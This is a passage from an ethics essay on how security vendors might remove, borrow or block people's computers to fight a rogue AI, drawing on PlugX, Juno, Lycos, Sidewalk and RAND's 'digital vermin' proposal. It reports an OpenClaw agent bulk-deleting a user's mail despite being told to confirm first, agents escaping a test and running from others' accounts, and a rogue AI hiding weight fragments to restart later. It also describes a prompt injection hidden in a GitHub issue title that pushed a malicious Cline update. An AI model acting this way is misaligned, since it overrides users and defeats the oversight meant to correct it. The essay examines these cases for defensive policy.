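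Sekoia could now send commands to all of these machines, and *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes two ways its researchers found to clean them. The first was to trigger PlugX's built-in command to delete itself, which took a single reply from the server. But this left the worm on any infected flash drive, so it could return when someone next used the drive. The second was to send a small program of Sekoia's own, which took six replies and cleaned both the computer and any infected flash drive plugged into it at the time.

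The second method put users' files at more risk. On an infected drive, PlugX moves the user's files into a hidden folder and leaves a shortcut that starts the worm when clicked. Sekoia's program would move the files back and delete the worm. It would also delete any documents the worm had copied to the drive to steal, though these copies might be the owner's only evidence of what the spies were after. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* describes this process as fully restoring the users' files, but Aimé and Meslay called it "very intrusive" because it rearranges folders and removes the copied documents.

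Sekoia worried about the legal problems of cleaning so many machines and left the decision to each country's authorities. The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* reports that a country listed the networks it wanted to clean and received access for three months. The authorities chose the networks through a web portal, and Sekoia's server sent the cleaning commands. This division was sensible because a government that could send its own code to the machines could have used the access to spy on people.

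Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that of the 34 countries that asked for data on their infections, 22 showed interest in cleaning and ten carried it out. The campaign relied mainly on the less intrusive method and sent 59,475 payloads to 5,539 internet addresses, almost eleven per address, perhaps because several computers shared an address or flash drives kept reinfecting them. Because the decision was left to states, most infected countries did nothing through the portal. Asking states was also not the same as asking the computers' owners, since a government can make cleaning lawful but can't consent for them.

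In the United States, the FBI obtained nine warrants in a row between August 2024 and January 2025 and worked with the French police to send the self-delete command. The command deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses over time, so it is unclear what share of infected computers the FBI cleaned.

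In its *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, the FBI again argued that telling owners first might let the hackers change the malware. That reason was weaker than it had been for Exchange, because the hackers no longer controlled the address and Aimé and Meslay had already publicly described the delete command. Finding the owners was a more serious obstacle, since many of the computers were in people's homes.

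### From asking first to telling afterwards

| | Coreflood, 2011 | Exchange, 2021 | PlugX in the US, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who permitted deletion** | Each owner, in writing | A court | A court |
| **When owners learned of it** | Before deletion | Afterwards, by email or through internet providers | Afterwards, through internet providers and public notices |
| **Whether owners could refuse** | Yes, including the stop command | No | No |
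| **What the FBI did not attempt** | Deletion where it had no written consent | Patching, or a search for other malware | Cleaning infected flash drives |

Late in the period between 2011 and 2025, the FBI went from asking owners' permission before deleting malware to notifying them afterwards. In 2017, it had a warrant to act against the Kelihos botnet but promised not to send commands to the infected machines. It only redirected their traffic to its own server, as Shostack explains.

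A 2016 change to the rules on warrants made these operations easier to authorise. The FBI had also gained confidence, since none of the 24 Coreflood victims reported any harm from its uninstall commands. But contacting owners had not become much harder. In 2011, the FBI couldn't contact the owners of hundreds of thousands of computers infected with Coreflood, and it treated this as a reason to leave the malware in place. By 2024, it was deleting malware from computers whose owners it couldn't contact.

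Presuming that a machine's owner consents to a deletion is most defensible when the code is certainly an intruder's, because almost every owner would want it gone. But the FBI was only sending orders to malware that it had studied for weeks or years, through a channel that the malware's makers had built. A rogue AI might have no delete command, and it might resist removal. A vendor whose customers had agreed to malware removal could still reach it through an endpoint security agent, but the vendor would have to judge for itself which programs were hostile.

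### Sefnit and the Tor network

In the summer of 2013, the number of people using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, seemed to rise by 600%. The cause was malware called Sefnit, which had installed Tor on infected computers so it could communicate in secret. Tor is legitimate software that journalists, dissidents and many others use by choice.

Microsoft removed the background service that Sefnit had added to these computers but left Tor's program files in place, according to a correction to CoinDesk's *Microsoft Destroys Bitcoin Mining Botnet Sefnit* (2014). Nobody lost the ability to use Tor. A story that spread in January 2014, claiming that Microsoft had secretly removed Tor, was mostly wrong. In one version, Security Affairs reported that Microsoft had deleted older versions of the Tor Browser from nearly two million machines without telling its customers or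 Tor's developers. Windows Report's *Microsoft did not remotely uninstall Tor software from computers to halt botnet* corrected that outlet's earlier account.

Microsoft had also consulted Tor's developers, according to a company statement that readers posted on the technology forum Slashdot (2014). Microsoft added the removal to its security products on October 27, 2013, and to the removal tool that comes with Windows updates on November 12. The complaint about secrecy is slightly better founded, since Microsoft's blog post on the clean-up came about two months later.

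Microsoft had already removed Sefnit from many of these machines. The leftover Tor service was doing nothing hostile, but it was still dangerous. In a post quoted in Help Net Security's *Sefnit Trojan endangers users even after removal*, Microsoft researcher Geoff McDonald called Tor "a good application" but explained that the copy Sefnit installed could not update itself, so any flaw found in it later would stay unpatched.

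Microsoft looked at how each copy of Tor was set up to tell whether Sefnit had installed it or a person had chosen it. According to a reader's summary on Slashdot, Microsoft asked Tor's developers whether anyone deliberately ran Tor the way Sefnit did, and they said no. The same program can therefore be hostile on one computer and welcome on another, depending on how it got there. Microsoft's remedy was also mild, because it left files from which an owner who did want Tor set up that way could have restarted it.

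### OpenClaw, planted and chosen

OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone can download, poses a harder version of the same problem. It runs on the user's computer, often with access to email, files and online accounts, and can act without waiting for instructions. Many people have installed it since its release in November 2025, but in early 2026 an attacker also installed it on thousands of computers whose owners hadn't asked for it (Krebs on Security, 2026).

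The attack went through Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's makers used an AI model to sort problem reports posted on GitHub. On January 28 the attacker posted a report whose title contained a hidden instruction to install a package. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed a second agent, OpenClaw, with full access to users' systems. The security firm grith.ai pointed out that the affected developers had trusted Cline but "never evaluated, never configured, and never consented to" OpenClaw.

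An antivirus rule that recognised OpenClaw's files would find the planted copies, but it would also find legitimate ones that people have connected to their calendars and used for months. To tell them apart, a vendor would have to check how each copy arrived and whether the owner uses it. A copy that appeared within minutes of the bad Cline update, and that the user had never opened, is almost certainly an intruder's. But checking whether someone uses an AI agent means looking at that person's activity, so a more accurate judgement intrudes more on privacy. For doubtful copies, it would be better to pause the program and ask the owner.

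An agent's bad behaviour doesn't settle whether a vendor may delete it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, had to run to her computer to stop her OpenClaw agent from deleting messages in bulk from her inbox. She had told it to confirm before acting. The agent was out of her control for a few minutes, but she had installed it herself, and a vendor that removed it would have been overriding her choice of software. Outsiders can also take over an agent if its owner leaves OpenClaw's control page open to the internet, as some users do. Closing that page and changing the passwords would shut the outsider out and let the owner keep the agent.

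A rogue AI could be even harder to recognise by its files. Anyone can download the weights that Claude Opus 4.6 installed in Palisade Research's experiments, so the same file might be on a student's laptop for a class project. If vendors deleted every copy of a model that a rogue AI had used, they would take something valuable from many people who had done nothing wrong. A rogue copy differs from the others in the instructions it runs on, where those instructions came from and what it does to other machines.

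### When the owner wants to keep it

Suppose Ruth's security software finds a rogue AI on her laptop, and she says she knows about it and wants to keep it. She may be a researcher who studies such systems, have come to depend on its help, or think shutting it down would be cruel. The argument for cleaning no longer applies, because the vendor would be taking something she values. The vendor also can't rely on her consent to malware removal, because she has just withdrawn it for this program.

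The offer to Coreflood's victims is a limited precedent for respecting Ruth's wish. Coreflood mainly stole from the owners of the computers it infected, so an owner who kept it was mainly risking their own money. But a rogue AI on Ruth's laptop could attack a hospital or copy itself to her neighbours' machines, so she has the same duty to other people as the owner of an unpatched computer.

Like that owner, she could meet the duty by disconnecting the machine. Security researchers keep samples of dangerous malware on isolated machines, and most antivirus products let users exclude chosen files from scanning for reasons like this. If Ruth's copy is attacking other machines, the vendor has a good reason to stop it, but protecting the people under attack justifies no more than that. A neighbour may restrain a dangerous dog, but a court or the local council decides whether to put it down. Once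 Ruth has refused the vendor's help, having sold her software gives it no special authority over her files. The vendor should quarantine the AI, which stops it from running without destroying it, and leave permanent deletion to someone with legal authority.

The vendor must also check that the refusal came from Ruth. Malware often adds itself to the list of files that antivirus software ignores, and an AI that controls her laptop could click "keep" on her behalf or write a convincing email in her name. The AI could also have lied to her about what it was doing. The vendor should tell her what it has seen the program do and confirm her answer through a channel the AI can't reach, such as a phone call. Until it hears from her, quarantine is safer than deletion, because the vendor can restore the program if it has misjudged her wishes.

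## Commandeering: using people's machines to defend others

Ruth gains almost nothing from a program that uses her graphics processor at night to look for attacks on hospitals, so the vendor's case for running it depends heavily on her agreement. Companies have tried to get this kind of agreement since at least 2001, usually to make money, and their record is poor.

### What borrowed machines could do

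A defender could use borrowed machines for their computing power and their position on the network. It could use the computing power to run AI models that read security logs for signs of an intruder, or to test a new patch on thousands of different set-ups. A machine in a good position on the network could scan the devices around it, relay messages for a hospital whose own connection was under attack, filter out a rogue AI's traffic, or help to flood the AI's servers.

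Scattered computers are best at work that splits into independent pieces. In the SETI@home project, volunteers' computers searched radio-telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Each computer downloaded a small piece of the recordings, analysed it while the screensaver was on, and sent back the result. According to InternetNews' *Juno to Establish Virtual Supercomputer Network*, the project had about 3 million volunteers in 2001, ran at 15 teraflops (15 trillion calculations a second) and cost around $500,000. The fastest single supercomputer at the time, IBM's ASCI White, ran at 12 teraflops and cost about $110 million.

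That was a bargain, but it came to only 5 million calculations a second for each volunteer, far less than a home computer could do even then. Many volunteers had presumably lost interest or only occasionally switched their computers on. A defender who adds up the power of everyone's processors will likewise overestimate the computing power available.

Large AI models are poorly suited to scattered hardware because the machines have to exchange intermediate results for every token. This is one reason Anthropic's television boxes were so slow. A defender would do better with a small model that fits on one machine, so that each machine could read its own batch of logs. But a hospital's logs may contain private information, and sending them to strangers' computers would expose it. A rogue AI that had entered some of those computers could also read the logs or send back false results. Giving the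 same batch to several machines would catch many false results but expose the logs to more people.

For most computing, then, a vendor would be better off renting servers, if it could still find some it trusted. Home machines are harder to replace when the defender needs a home internet connection. Include Security's *The Smart TV in Your Living Room Is a Node* (2026) explains that many websites block or slow requests from data centres, so companies that collect web data pay to send their requests through people's homes. A rogue AI could block data centres too, and defenders might then need home connections to observe its servers.

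### Juno Online

Juno Online Services was an American internet provider with about 14.2 million registered subscribers, many of them on a free, ad-supported service. In early 2001 it planned to sell the unused processing power of subscribers' computers to drug companies and medical researchers. It posted new terms on its website on January 18, two weeks before it announced the plan.

Under the new terms, Juno could install "computational software" that "may require you to leave your computer turned on at all times". Subscribers had to agree not to disable the software. If they connected too rarely, Juno could make their computers dial in to deliver results, and they would pay for the call. They were also responsible for any maintenance problems caused by leaving the computer on. Christopher Savage, a telecommunications lawyer, told InternetNews that the terms gave Juno a "seemingly unlimited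 right" to run computations without making clear what it was computing.

Juno's chief executive, Charles Ardai, promised that nobody would have to do anything without their consent. He said free subscribers could take part, pay for the service or find another provider. Trading computing power for internet access could have been fair if Juno had explained it clearly. But paying subscribers already paid for their access, and Juno told them in February and again on March 5 that they would not have to take part. On March 13, Ardai emailed everyone a revised agreement that applied the same terms to paying subscribers. It took effect immediately, and continuing to use Juno counted as accepting it.

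New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated and found that subscribers had not validly agreed, according to InternetNews' *Juno Settles With NY on Service Agreement*. He found that Juno had misled its paying subscribers by promising to leave them out and then including them eight days later. He called the change coercive because it took effect at once, leaving nobody time to consider it or find another provider. Juno had also put the new terms in a fifteen-page email without highlighting or describing them, and he found this notice "insufficient to support a claim of voluntary consent".

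Juno, which never ran the project, paid $30,000 towards the cost of the investigation and agreed to tell subscribers about important changes, normally 30 days ahead, with a short description of each. It denied breaking the law. It admitted drafting some of its messages badly, but said it had only meant to use the computers of people who actively agreed.

Spitzer objected to how Juno announced its terms, not to what they required. Under the settlement, Juno could have brought back the same clause with a month's notice and still treated silence as acceptance. The notice would have helped attentive subscribers, but so few people read terms that most would probably have missed the clause again. A company can give the legally required notice of a change without finding out whether anyone agrees to it.

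### Lycos Europe

The web portal company Lycos Europe did find willing users. In late November 2004 it was encouraging people to download a screensaver called Make Love Not Spam, which sent a stream of requests to spammers' websites whenever the computer was idle. If enough computers took part, the sites would slow down and cost more to run. According to Virus Bulletin's *Lycos turns hippy on spam* (2004), Lycos took the precautions of choosing the targets by hand from lists of sites advertised in spam and running a "health check" on each server to avoid knocking it out completely.

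At least two sites reportedly went down anyway. Ilett (2004), in *Antispam screensaver downs two sites in China*, reported that the monitoring company Netcraft had found them offline. Malte Pollmann of Lycos told Netcraft that the screensaver had stopped targeting both sites on November 9 and that they had probably moved or closed. He denied that it had launched a denial-of-service attack, which knocks a site offline with too much traffic, saying that it always left spammers at least 5% of their bandwidth. Lycos may have been right about the two sites, but cutting someone's bandwidth to 5% is still an attack.

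Some companies that carry internet traffic blocked the campaign's website. One of them, MCI, showed its users a message saying that "attacking spammers is wrong". Lycos withdrew the screensaver on December 2, after more than 110,000 downloads, and ended the campaign four days later. According to Virus Bulletin's *DDoS stunt over* (2004), Lycos said it had wanted to start a debate and had succeeded. By then someone was emailing people a fake copy of the screensaver that recorded what they typed.

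The people who downloaded the real screensaver knew what it was for and wanted to help, so Lycos had their consent to use their computers. But they could only consent to what happened to their own property, just as someone who lends a friend a car can't give him permission to ram a neighbour's gate with it. The spammers had not agreed to the attack, and neither had anyone whose website shared a server with theirs.

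Schneier on Security's *Striking Back Against Spammers* (2004) called Lycos's campaign "vigilante justice" because it punished people before anyone had found them guilty, and warned that the targets might strike back. Lycos's supporters could argue that spammers had lost any right to complain. The objection about guilt is weaker against a rogue AI, since stopping an attack in progress isn't punishment and an AI probably has no right to a trial. But the AI may be running on a server that belongs to one of its victims. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their test in July 2026, they worked from a Modal customer's application and from other people's accounts. A flood of traffic aimed at the agents would have hit these people first.

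A reader of Schneier's post pointed out another problem, that spammers could direct the screensaver at any website by putting its address in their messages. A rogue AI could do the same by making a hospital's server look like one of its own. Checking every target by hand, as Lycos did, reduces this danger but takes time that a defender may not have.

People who lend their machines can get into trouble too. MCI's message told users that it had logged their addresses and would report them to their internet providers. The law firm Pinsent Masons said at the time that such attacks were a grey area in British law, because the main computer crime statute dated from before the World Wide Web. Parliament amended the law to cover them in 2006, so a Briton who knowingly joined a similar campaign today could be committing a crime, even if a respected security company organised it.

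### Volunteer computing

Folding@home, which began at Stanford University in 2000, uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins fold. Volunteers download a program that does only this, choose when it runs and how much computing power it uses, and can remove it at any time. When the project began studying the coronavirus in 2020, more than a million people joined within months. Together, their machines passed one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second, which was faster than any supercomputer of the time.

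Folding@home's volunteers pay for their own electricity, much as people who drive for a charity pay for their petrol. Their consent is clearer than that of Juno's subscribers, who could be enrolled because they hadn't read an email. Folding@home's protein simulations also don't attack anyone, unlike the Lycos screensaver.

A security company could offer its customers a program like Folding@home for defensive work. Recruiting would be easier because the company's software is already on their machines with deep privileges. But that also removes a safeguard, because the company could start the work before explaining it to customers, without having to persuade each of them to install something as Folding@home does.

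### Sharing by default: Windows and Amazon Sidewalk

Some companies use their customers' machines in small ways to serve other people, and do so by default. When Windows 10 came out in July 2015, its Home and Pro editions used customers' internet connections to send pieces of updates to strangers' computers, as The Next Web's *Windows 10 uses your bandwidth to send other people updates* (2015) reported. Customers whose providers charged by the gigabyte could have paid for strangers' downloads.

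Windows computers still share updates with each other by default, but Microsoft's *Delivery Optimization workflow* says they now do so only within the local network, usually a single home or office. A computer that receives a piece of an update checks the piece's fingerprint before using it, so an infected computer can't pass on a false update. Microsoft's *Delivery Optimization reference* lists default limits including 20 gigabytes of uploads a month, a fifth of the disk space and no uploads on battery power. Users can also turn the feature off.

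If a rogue AI attacked a vendor's download servers, users' computers could still pass a signed patch to one another over the internet. This would be commandeering, since each computer would be working for strangers, but it is probably the easiest kind to justify. The computers that send the patch received it the same way, and their owners are safer when other people's computers are patched.

Amazon's Sidewalk network is harder to judge. Echo speakers and Ring cameras use a little of their owners' internet connections to connect neighbours' devices, such as a pet tracker or a sensor too far from its own Wi-Fi. In January 2026, Amazon emailed Canadian customers that it would switch Sidewalk on for them on February 26 unless they opted out. iPhone in Canada's *Amazon Sidewalk Arrives in Canada Feb. 26* (2026) gives the limit on data use as 500 megabytes a month. It also quotes the new terms,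 which are short and clearly state that Sidewalk will use customers' bandwidth and their devices' approximate location.

Amazon gave its Canadian customers about as much notice as New York had required of Juno, and it told them what Sidewalk was for and how to opt out. But when the email arrived, the website iPhone in Canada could not yet find the switch in the app. Sidewalk's data limit can also change, because Amazon reviews it every year as household internet use grows. Ring's *Amazon Sidewalk* now puts the limit at 0.15% of an average American household's use.

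Ring says Sidewalk covers about 95% of the United States. Amazon could hardly have reached that coverage if owners had had to sign up, and the figure is poor evidence that they like the idea. On Dougherty's account, owners who never noticed the email have not consented. Still, they have little to complain about if Sidewalk uses only as much of their data as a few minutes of video would and they can use the network themselves. Running Ruth's graphics processor for weeks would take more from her and give her less in return, so a vendor can't cite Sidewalk as a precedent.

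### A miner and traffic relays

In July 2021 the antivirus company NortonLifeLock began offering Norton Crypto, a program that earned the cryptocurrency Ethereum on customers' idle computers. The company kept 15% of the proceeds. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reports that customers had to agree before the program ran, and that it needed a graphics card with at least six gigabytes of memory, which many home computers lack.

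Norton therefore did better than Juno at asking permission, but not at letting people opt out later. To remove the miner, customers had to turn off the protection that stops malware from tampering with Norton and then delete a file by hand, and many said they had trouble doing so. Fees also kept some people from withdrawing small earnings. The security researcher Chris Vickery argued that customers were spending more on electricity than they earned. Norton disabled the miner after Ethereum changed its design so that graphics cards could no longer mine it.

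Customers were angry even though the program was optional. One wrote that Norton ought to be detecting hidden miners instead of installing its own. A vendor that borrowed processors could leave its own customers less protected, because customers who lose trust in their security software may remove it.

Apps that turn televisions and phones into relays for other people's traffic are more worrying. A relay company pays app makers to include its code, then sells access to the internet connections of people who install the apps. In June 2026 the tracking company Spur found such code in 42% of the apps available for LG televisions and more than a quarter of those for Samsung televisions, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

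Bright Data, which says it runs the largest network of this kind, does ask users for permission. A screen in one television app, Petflix, said that Bright Data would "occasionally" use the viewer's device and internet address in exchange for fewer advertisements. Include Security found that the company's settings allowed up to 200 gigabytes a month over Wi-Fi, which is ten times the limit for sharing Windows updates and more than most people would understand by "occasionally". Another table in the settings gave a default of 500 megabytes, so it is unclear how much a typical device carries.

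The settings also allowed a phone to count as "idle" while its owner was looking at the screen or talking on it, as long as the battery, processor and memory stayed within certain limits. In Uzbekistan and Oman, a phone could keep relaying until its battery fell to 1%. On iPhones, the relay traffic bypassed any virtual private network the owner had set up, so employers and parents who monitor traffic that way wouldn't see it.

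Relays can harm the people who host them. On July 2, 2026, the FBI seized hundreds of web domains linked to NetNut, a relay service that used at least two million devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) counted 316 groups of criminals and spies that appeared to use NetNut in a single week in June. Websites may block a home's IP address because of what strangers do through the relay, and attackers can use the relay to reach other devices in the home. KrebsOnSecurity reports that criminals built a huge botnet, Kimwolf, by using another relay network, IPIDEA, to infect television boxes behind people's routers.

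Relay companies often say that device owners have agreed to the use of their devices. After acting against IPIDEA in January 2026, Google called such claims "often incorrect or overstated", SecurityWeek reports. A defender could ask owners for consent more honestly and keep criminals off its network, but a rogue AI could still capture its relays, which is the same risk that Madhavapeddy's antibotty network carries.

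### Does idle capacity cost nothing?

People who break into computers have long claimed that using idle machines does no harm. In *Are Computer Hacker Break-ins Ethical?* (1990), Spafford replied that owners keep spare capacity for "future needs and sudden surges of activity". If many outsiders used that capacity, the machines might be overloaded when their owners needed them, and the outsiders could be hard to remove. He also argued that outsiders may not use an idle computer, just as they may not drive off in a parked car or hold a party in a house while its owner is at work.

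The point about surges is convincing for a hospital's server but less so for Ruth's laptop at three in the morning, because a well-written program could stop as soon as she touched the keyboard. But it matters a lot who decides when a machine is idle, and Bright Data's settings are a warning against leaving that decision to the borrower.

The comparison with a car isn't exact either, because a car can be in only one place, while a processor can do a stranger's work and be free again a moment later. A better comparison might be someone who sits in Ruth's garden while she is out and leaves no trace. Most people would still think he should have asked. The reasoning behind the means principle explains why. Owning something includes deciding who uses it, even when the use does no damage.

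Using idle processors costs money because they draw more power when they work. Suppose, for illustration, that a vendor borrows 10 million computers for eight hours every night, each draws an extra 60 watts, and electricity costs 17 cents a kilowatt-hour.

| | One computer | 10 million computers |
|---|---|---|
| **Extra power while working** | 60 watts | 600 megawatts |
| **Extra energy each night** | 0.48 kilowatt-hours | 4.8 million kilowatt-hours |
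| **Cost each night** | About 8 cents | About $820,000 |
| **Cost each year** | About $30 | About $300 million |

Six hundred megawatts is roughly the output of a medium-sized power station. The cost to each owner depends heavily on the machine. A gaming computer that drew 300 extra watts would cost about $150 more a year to run, and a laptop that would otherwise have been asleep might cost more to use than one that was already on. These figures leave out fan noise, wear and the cost of cooling the room in summer.

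Borrowing a machine would cost its owner eight cents a night, or less than 60 cents a week, which most owners would barely notice. But a vendor that didn't reimburse its customers would shift $300 million a year onto them and have little reason to ask whether the work was worth that much. If it had to pay, it would compare the cost with that of renting servers, which might do the same work with less electricity.

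### What valid consent would require

Ruth's vendor could ask her, on a screen with no other questions, whether it may use her graphics processor between midnight and 6 a.m. for the next 30 days to look for attacks on hospitals. It would tell her on the same screen that the program draws at most 60 extra watts, stops when she uses the laptop and never sends traffic to an attacker. It would offer her $2 for the electricity, slightly more than the cost at 17 cents a kilowatt-hour. "No" would be as easy to press as "yes", and she would keep getting patches and malware protection whichever she chose.

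A vendor's request to use someone's machine to defend others has to be separate from the licence, which the user probably won't read, and from her security updates, so that she doesn't say yes just to keep getting patches.

She also needs to know what her machine will be used for. Petflix promised on screen that Bright Data would use people's addresses only for "approved business-related use cases", which could mean almost anything. A vendor that has asked to use her machine to look for attacks on hospitals should ask again before using it to help an army or train a commercial product. A clearly stated purpose isn't enough if the work harms other people, as the Lycos campaign showed.

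Limits should be set as numbers that Ruth can check, in units such as watts, hours and gigabytes. Terms like "occasionally" and "when idle" leave too much to the vendor's judgment. The software should enforce the limits itself and show her what it has used. If the vendor wants to raise the limits, it should ask her, since she agreed only to the old ones.

It is less obvious that the vendor has to pay. Folding@home's volunteers bear their own costs, and their consent is valid. Strictly speaking, Ruth only needs to know what lending her processor will cost her. But a security company usually has more money than its customers and can estimate the cost better, so it should offer to pay unless they choose to donate. It should also cover any damage or trouble its work causes them. Criminals use offers of payment as bait, and Google warns people to be very wary of apps that offer money for "unused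 bandwidth", so the vendor would have to give customers a way to check that its offer was real.

Finally, Ruth has to be able to change her mind. One click should stop the work at once and remove the program. Removing it shouldn't weaken her other protection the way removing Norton's miner did, so the borrowing program should be separate from the security agent. If the laptop belongs to her employer, the vendor needs to ask the employer instead.

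### Would enough owners agree in time?

A defender might object that under these conditions it would recruit too few machines, too late, because so many people ignore prompts. Amazon's Sidewalk network, for example, reached most of the United States because Amazon enrolled people's devices without asking first.

Recruiting 10 million computers from volunteers is more feasible than it looks. Windows alone runs on 1.4 billion active devices, so fewer than one in a hundred of their owners would have to agree. Lycos distributed 110,000 copies of its screensaver within weeks to fight junk mail, a less urgent problem than a rogue AI. Many of the volunteered machines would be too weak to be useful, but others would belong to gamers with powerful graphics cards, who often join such projects.

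Vendors could also build a reserve of machines before an emergency, much as blood banks keep lists of donors they can call. A vendor would ask customers in advance whether it may use their machines in a crisis, for which tasks and for how long. It could test the system once a year, which would remind people that they had signed up and give them a chance to leave. Agreement given calmly in advance is also better evidence of what people want than agreement given in a panic.

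A reserve works well for computing power, because one volunteer's processor is about as good as another's, but much less well when the defender needs machines in particular places. If 1% of households volunteered, a vendor could look for infected devices in roughly 1% of homes and would learn little about the rest. Volunteers across the country also couldn't filter traffic for a hospital if the attack came through routers whose owners hadn't volunteered. For these tasks the objection is right, and a vendor that kept to the conditions would have to do without some of the machines it needed most.

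## Denying machines to a rogue AI: when blocking becomes taking

A vendor that can't recruit enough machines might still try to keep them out of a rogue AI's reach. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that an AI that had spread widely across personal computers would be much harder to shut down than one in data centres. That is a good reason to keep a rogue AI off personal computers, but some ways of doing so also lock owners out of their own machines.

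### From a restart to an empty disk

| Measure | What the owner loses | For how long | Whether ordinary agreement to security software covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closing a hole** | Usually a restart | Minutes | Yes |
| **Cutting the machine off the network** | Email, websites and online files; programs on the machine still work | Until someone reconnects it | Usually for a company whose product includes isolation; doubtful at home |
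| **Slowing it or switching it off** | Some speed, or everything the machine does | Until the vendor lifts the limit | No, beyond stopping a hostile program |
| **Filling its spare capacity** | Room to run demanding programs, and some electricity | As long as the blocking program runs | No |
| **Erasing it** | Every file without a backup | Permanently | No |

This order is rough, because the harm depends on what the machine is used for. An hour offline could harm a hospital more than erasing her old tablet would harm Ruth. Filling a machine ranks above switching it off because a machine with no room left may be just as useless to its owner, who still pays to run it. But filling a machine gently can do less harm than restarting it.

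Disconnecting a machine from the network is often the first step against an intruder. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) gives a sample plan for a server infected with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. In it, staff unplug the network cable, block traffic to the attacker's server and copy the whole disk before wiping it. This order also suits the owner, because anyone can plug the cable back in and the copy preserves files that wiping would destroy.

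Whether a customer has agreed to isolation depends partly on the machine's condition. *Bending the Curve* (Flowerday, Lipskiy and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model of epidemics to ransomware. A susceptible machine is open to attack, an exposed one contains an intruder that isn't yet known to have spread, and an infectious one is passing the intrusion on. A company that bought a security agent with an isolation feature almost certainly wants it to isolate infectious machines, and probably exposed ones. The purchase is much weaker evidence that the company agreed to let the vendor disconnect machines that are only susceptible. Ruth might accept a few hours offline while her antivirus software dealt with an infection, but she would hardly expect to lose her connection because of an infection in someone else's house.

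Slowing Ruth's processor might make her laptop not worth capturing while leaving it fast enough for email. Switching the laptop off stops her from using it at all, and can do lasting damage if it happens at the wrong moment. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists interrupting an operation between its destructive and constructive steps as one way that attempts to control an AI can go wrong. For example, if a vendor switched off a clinic's server after it had deleted the old records but before it had saved the new ones, the clinic could lose both.

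These measures could also last far longer than owners expect. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic "circuit breakers" that reset quickly after accidents, such as AI systems caught in a runaway feedback loop. For a hostile AI, it recommends keeping each restriction until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The AI might have split its weights among consumer devices and left a program to monitor the news and restart the AI once the restrictions end.

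It would be hard to prove that Ruth's laptop held no such fragment, so the laptop could stay offline for months without any evidence that it held one. Gruetzemacher points out that leaving the restrictions in place indefinitely would be the surest protection, but thinks this is unlikely unless the damage had been close to existential.

Erasing every disk would remove most hidden fragments of the AI, but also people's photographs, tax records and unfinished work. Consent to malware removal doesn't cover that, because nearly everything the vendor would delete is the owner's own data.

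### Filling spare capacity

Programs on the same computer compete for memory and processor time, so a defender could try to leave a rogue AI too little of either. Suppose Ruth's graphics card has 16 gigabytes of memory and the AI needs 14. If a blocking program reserves three gigabytes, only 13 remain and the AI won't fit. The blocking program doesn't have to calculate anything, so it uses little extra electricity. But an AI with administrator rights could close the program, or move part of its work into the laptop's ordinary memory and run more slowly.

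A more aggressive version is "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing resources wherever the AI had spread. Vermeer (2025) describes them in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American think tank RAND. The idea came from a RAND colleague, Edward Geist. Vermeer compares digital vermin to a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting new processes until it overwhelms the computer, and to malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency, except that they would do useless calculations instead of mining.

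Vermeer lists three things they would need. They would need to break into computers and stay there, which Vermeer thinks is realistic because a rogue AI that had spread so widely would presumably have the same skills. They would also need to rewrite themselves well enough to settle in new systems and compete with the AI, and Vermeer is unsure that they could. Ideally, they would have a kill switch so that people could stop them once the crisis was over.

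Vermeer treats the kill switch as optional, because the rogue AI might find it and use it against the programs, and because stopping the AI might matter more than recovering afterwards. Owners would disagree, because without a switch they might never get their computers' capacity back, and the programs would have the faults of earlier "good worms" and also be able to change themselves.

The paper warns that AI tools of this kind could have unintended consequences, escape control or contain weaknesses that the rogue AI could exploit. Vermeer still thinks they are more likely to work and less destructive than the paper's other two options, shutting down the global internet and setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer considers all three only for an AI that is spreading worldwide and threatens imminent catastrophe. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026),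 Vermeer complains that people suggest "wild options" without considering whether they would work or would create as many problems as they solved.

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper, doubts that digital vermin are the right tool for the first stage of a crisis, because they wouldn't immediately cut the AI off from the data centres, networks and power it depends on. Gruetzemacher would rather use them after other measures had contained the AI, to help remove what was left of it. But by then people would have more time to ask owners for permission, so there would be less excuse for filling their machines without it.

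A vendor could avoid some of these dangers. It already has access to its customers' machines, so its blocking program wouldn't need to break in, copy itself or evolve. The vendor could also sign the program and give it an expiry date. But a vendor with that much control might not need to fill anything, since it could let the graphics card run only programs that Ruth had approved. Filling would then be a fallback in case the AI disguised itself as an approved program.

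### Why Quong's test isn't enough

Under Quong's test, a defender who fills Ruth's graphics card isn't using it. The defender's aim is to leave the AI nowhere to run, and that aim would also be served if her card had never existed.

Suppose burglars have been hiding stolen goods in people's garages, and while Ruth is away, a neighbour fills her garage with sandbags to keep them out. The neighbour has no use for the garage and would be happier if it didn't exist. But Ruth still can't park her car there, and she never agreed to the sandbags.

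Quong defends the means principle on the ground that unauthorised use takes away some of the owner's control, which comes closer to describing Ruth's complaint. In a passage that Parry quotes in *The Scope of the Means Principle*, Quong argues that owning things gives people an area of life in which their decisions are "sovereign". The neighbour has taken some of that control from Ruth without using her garage.

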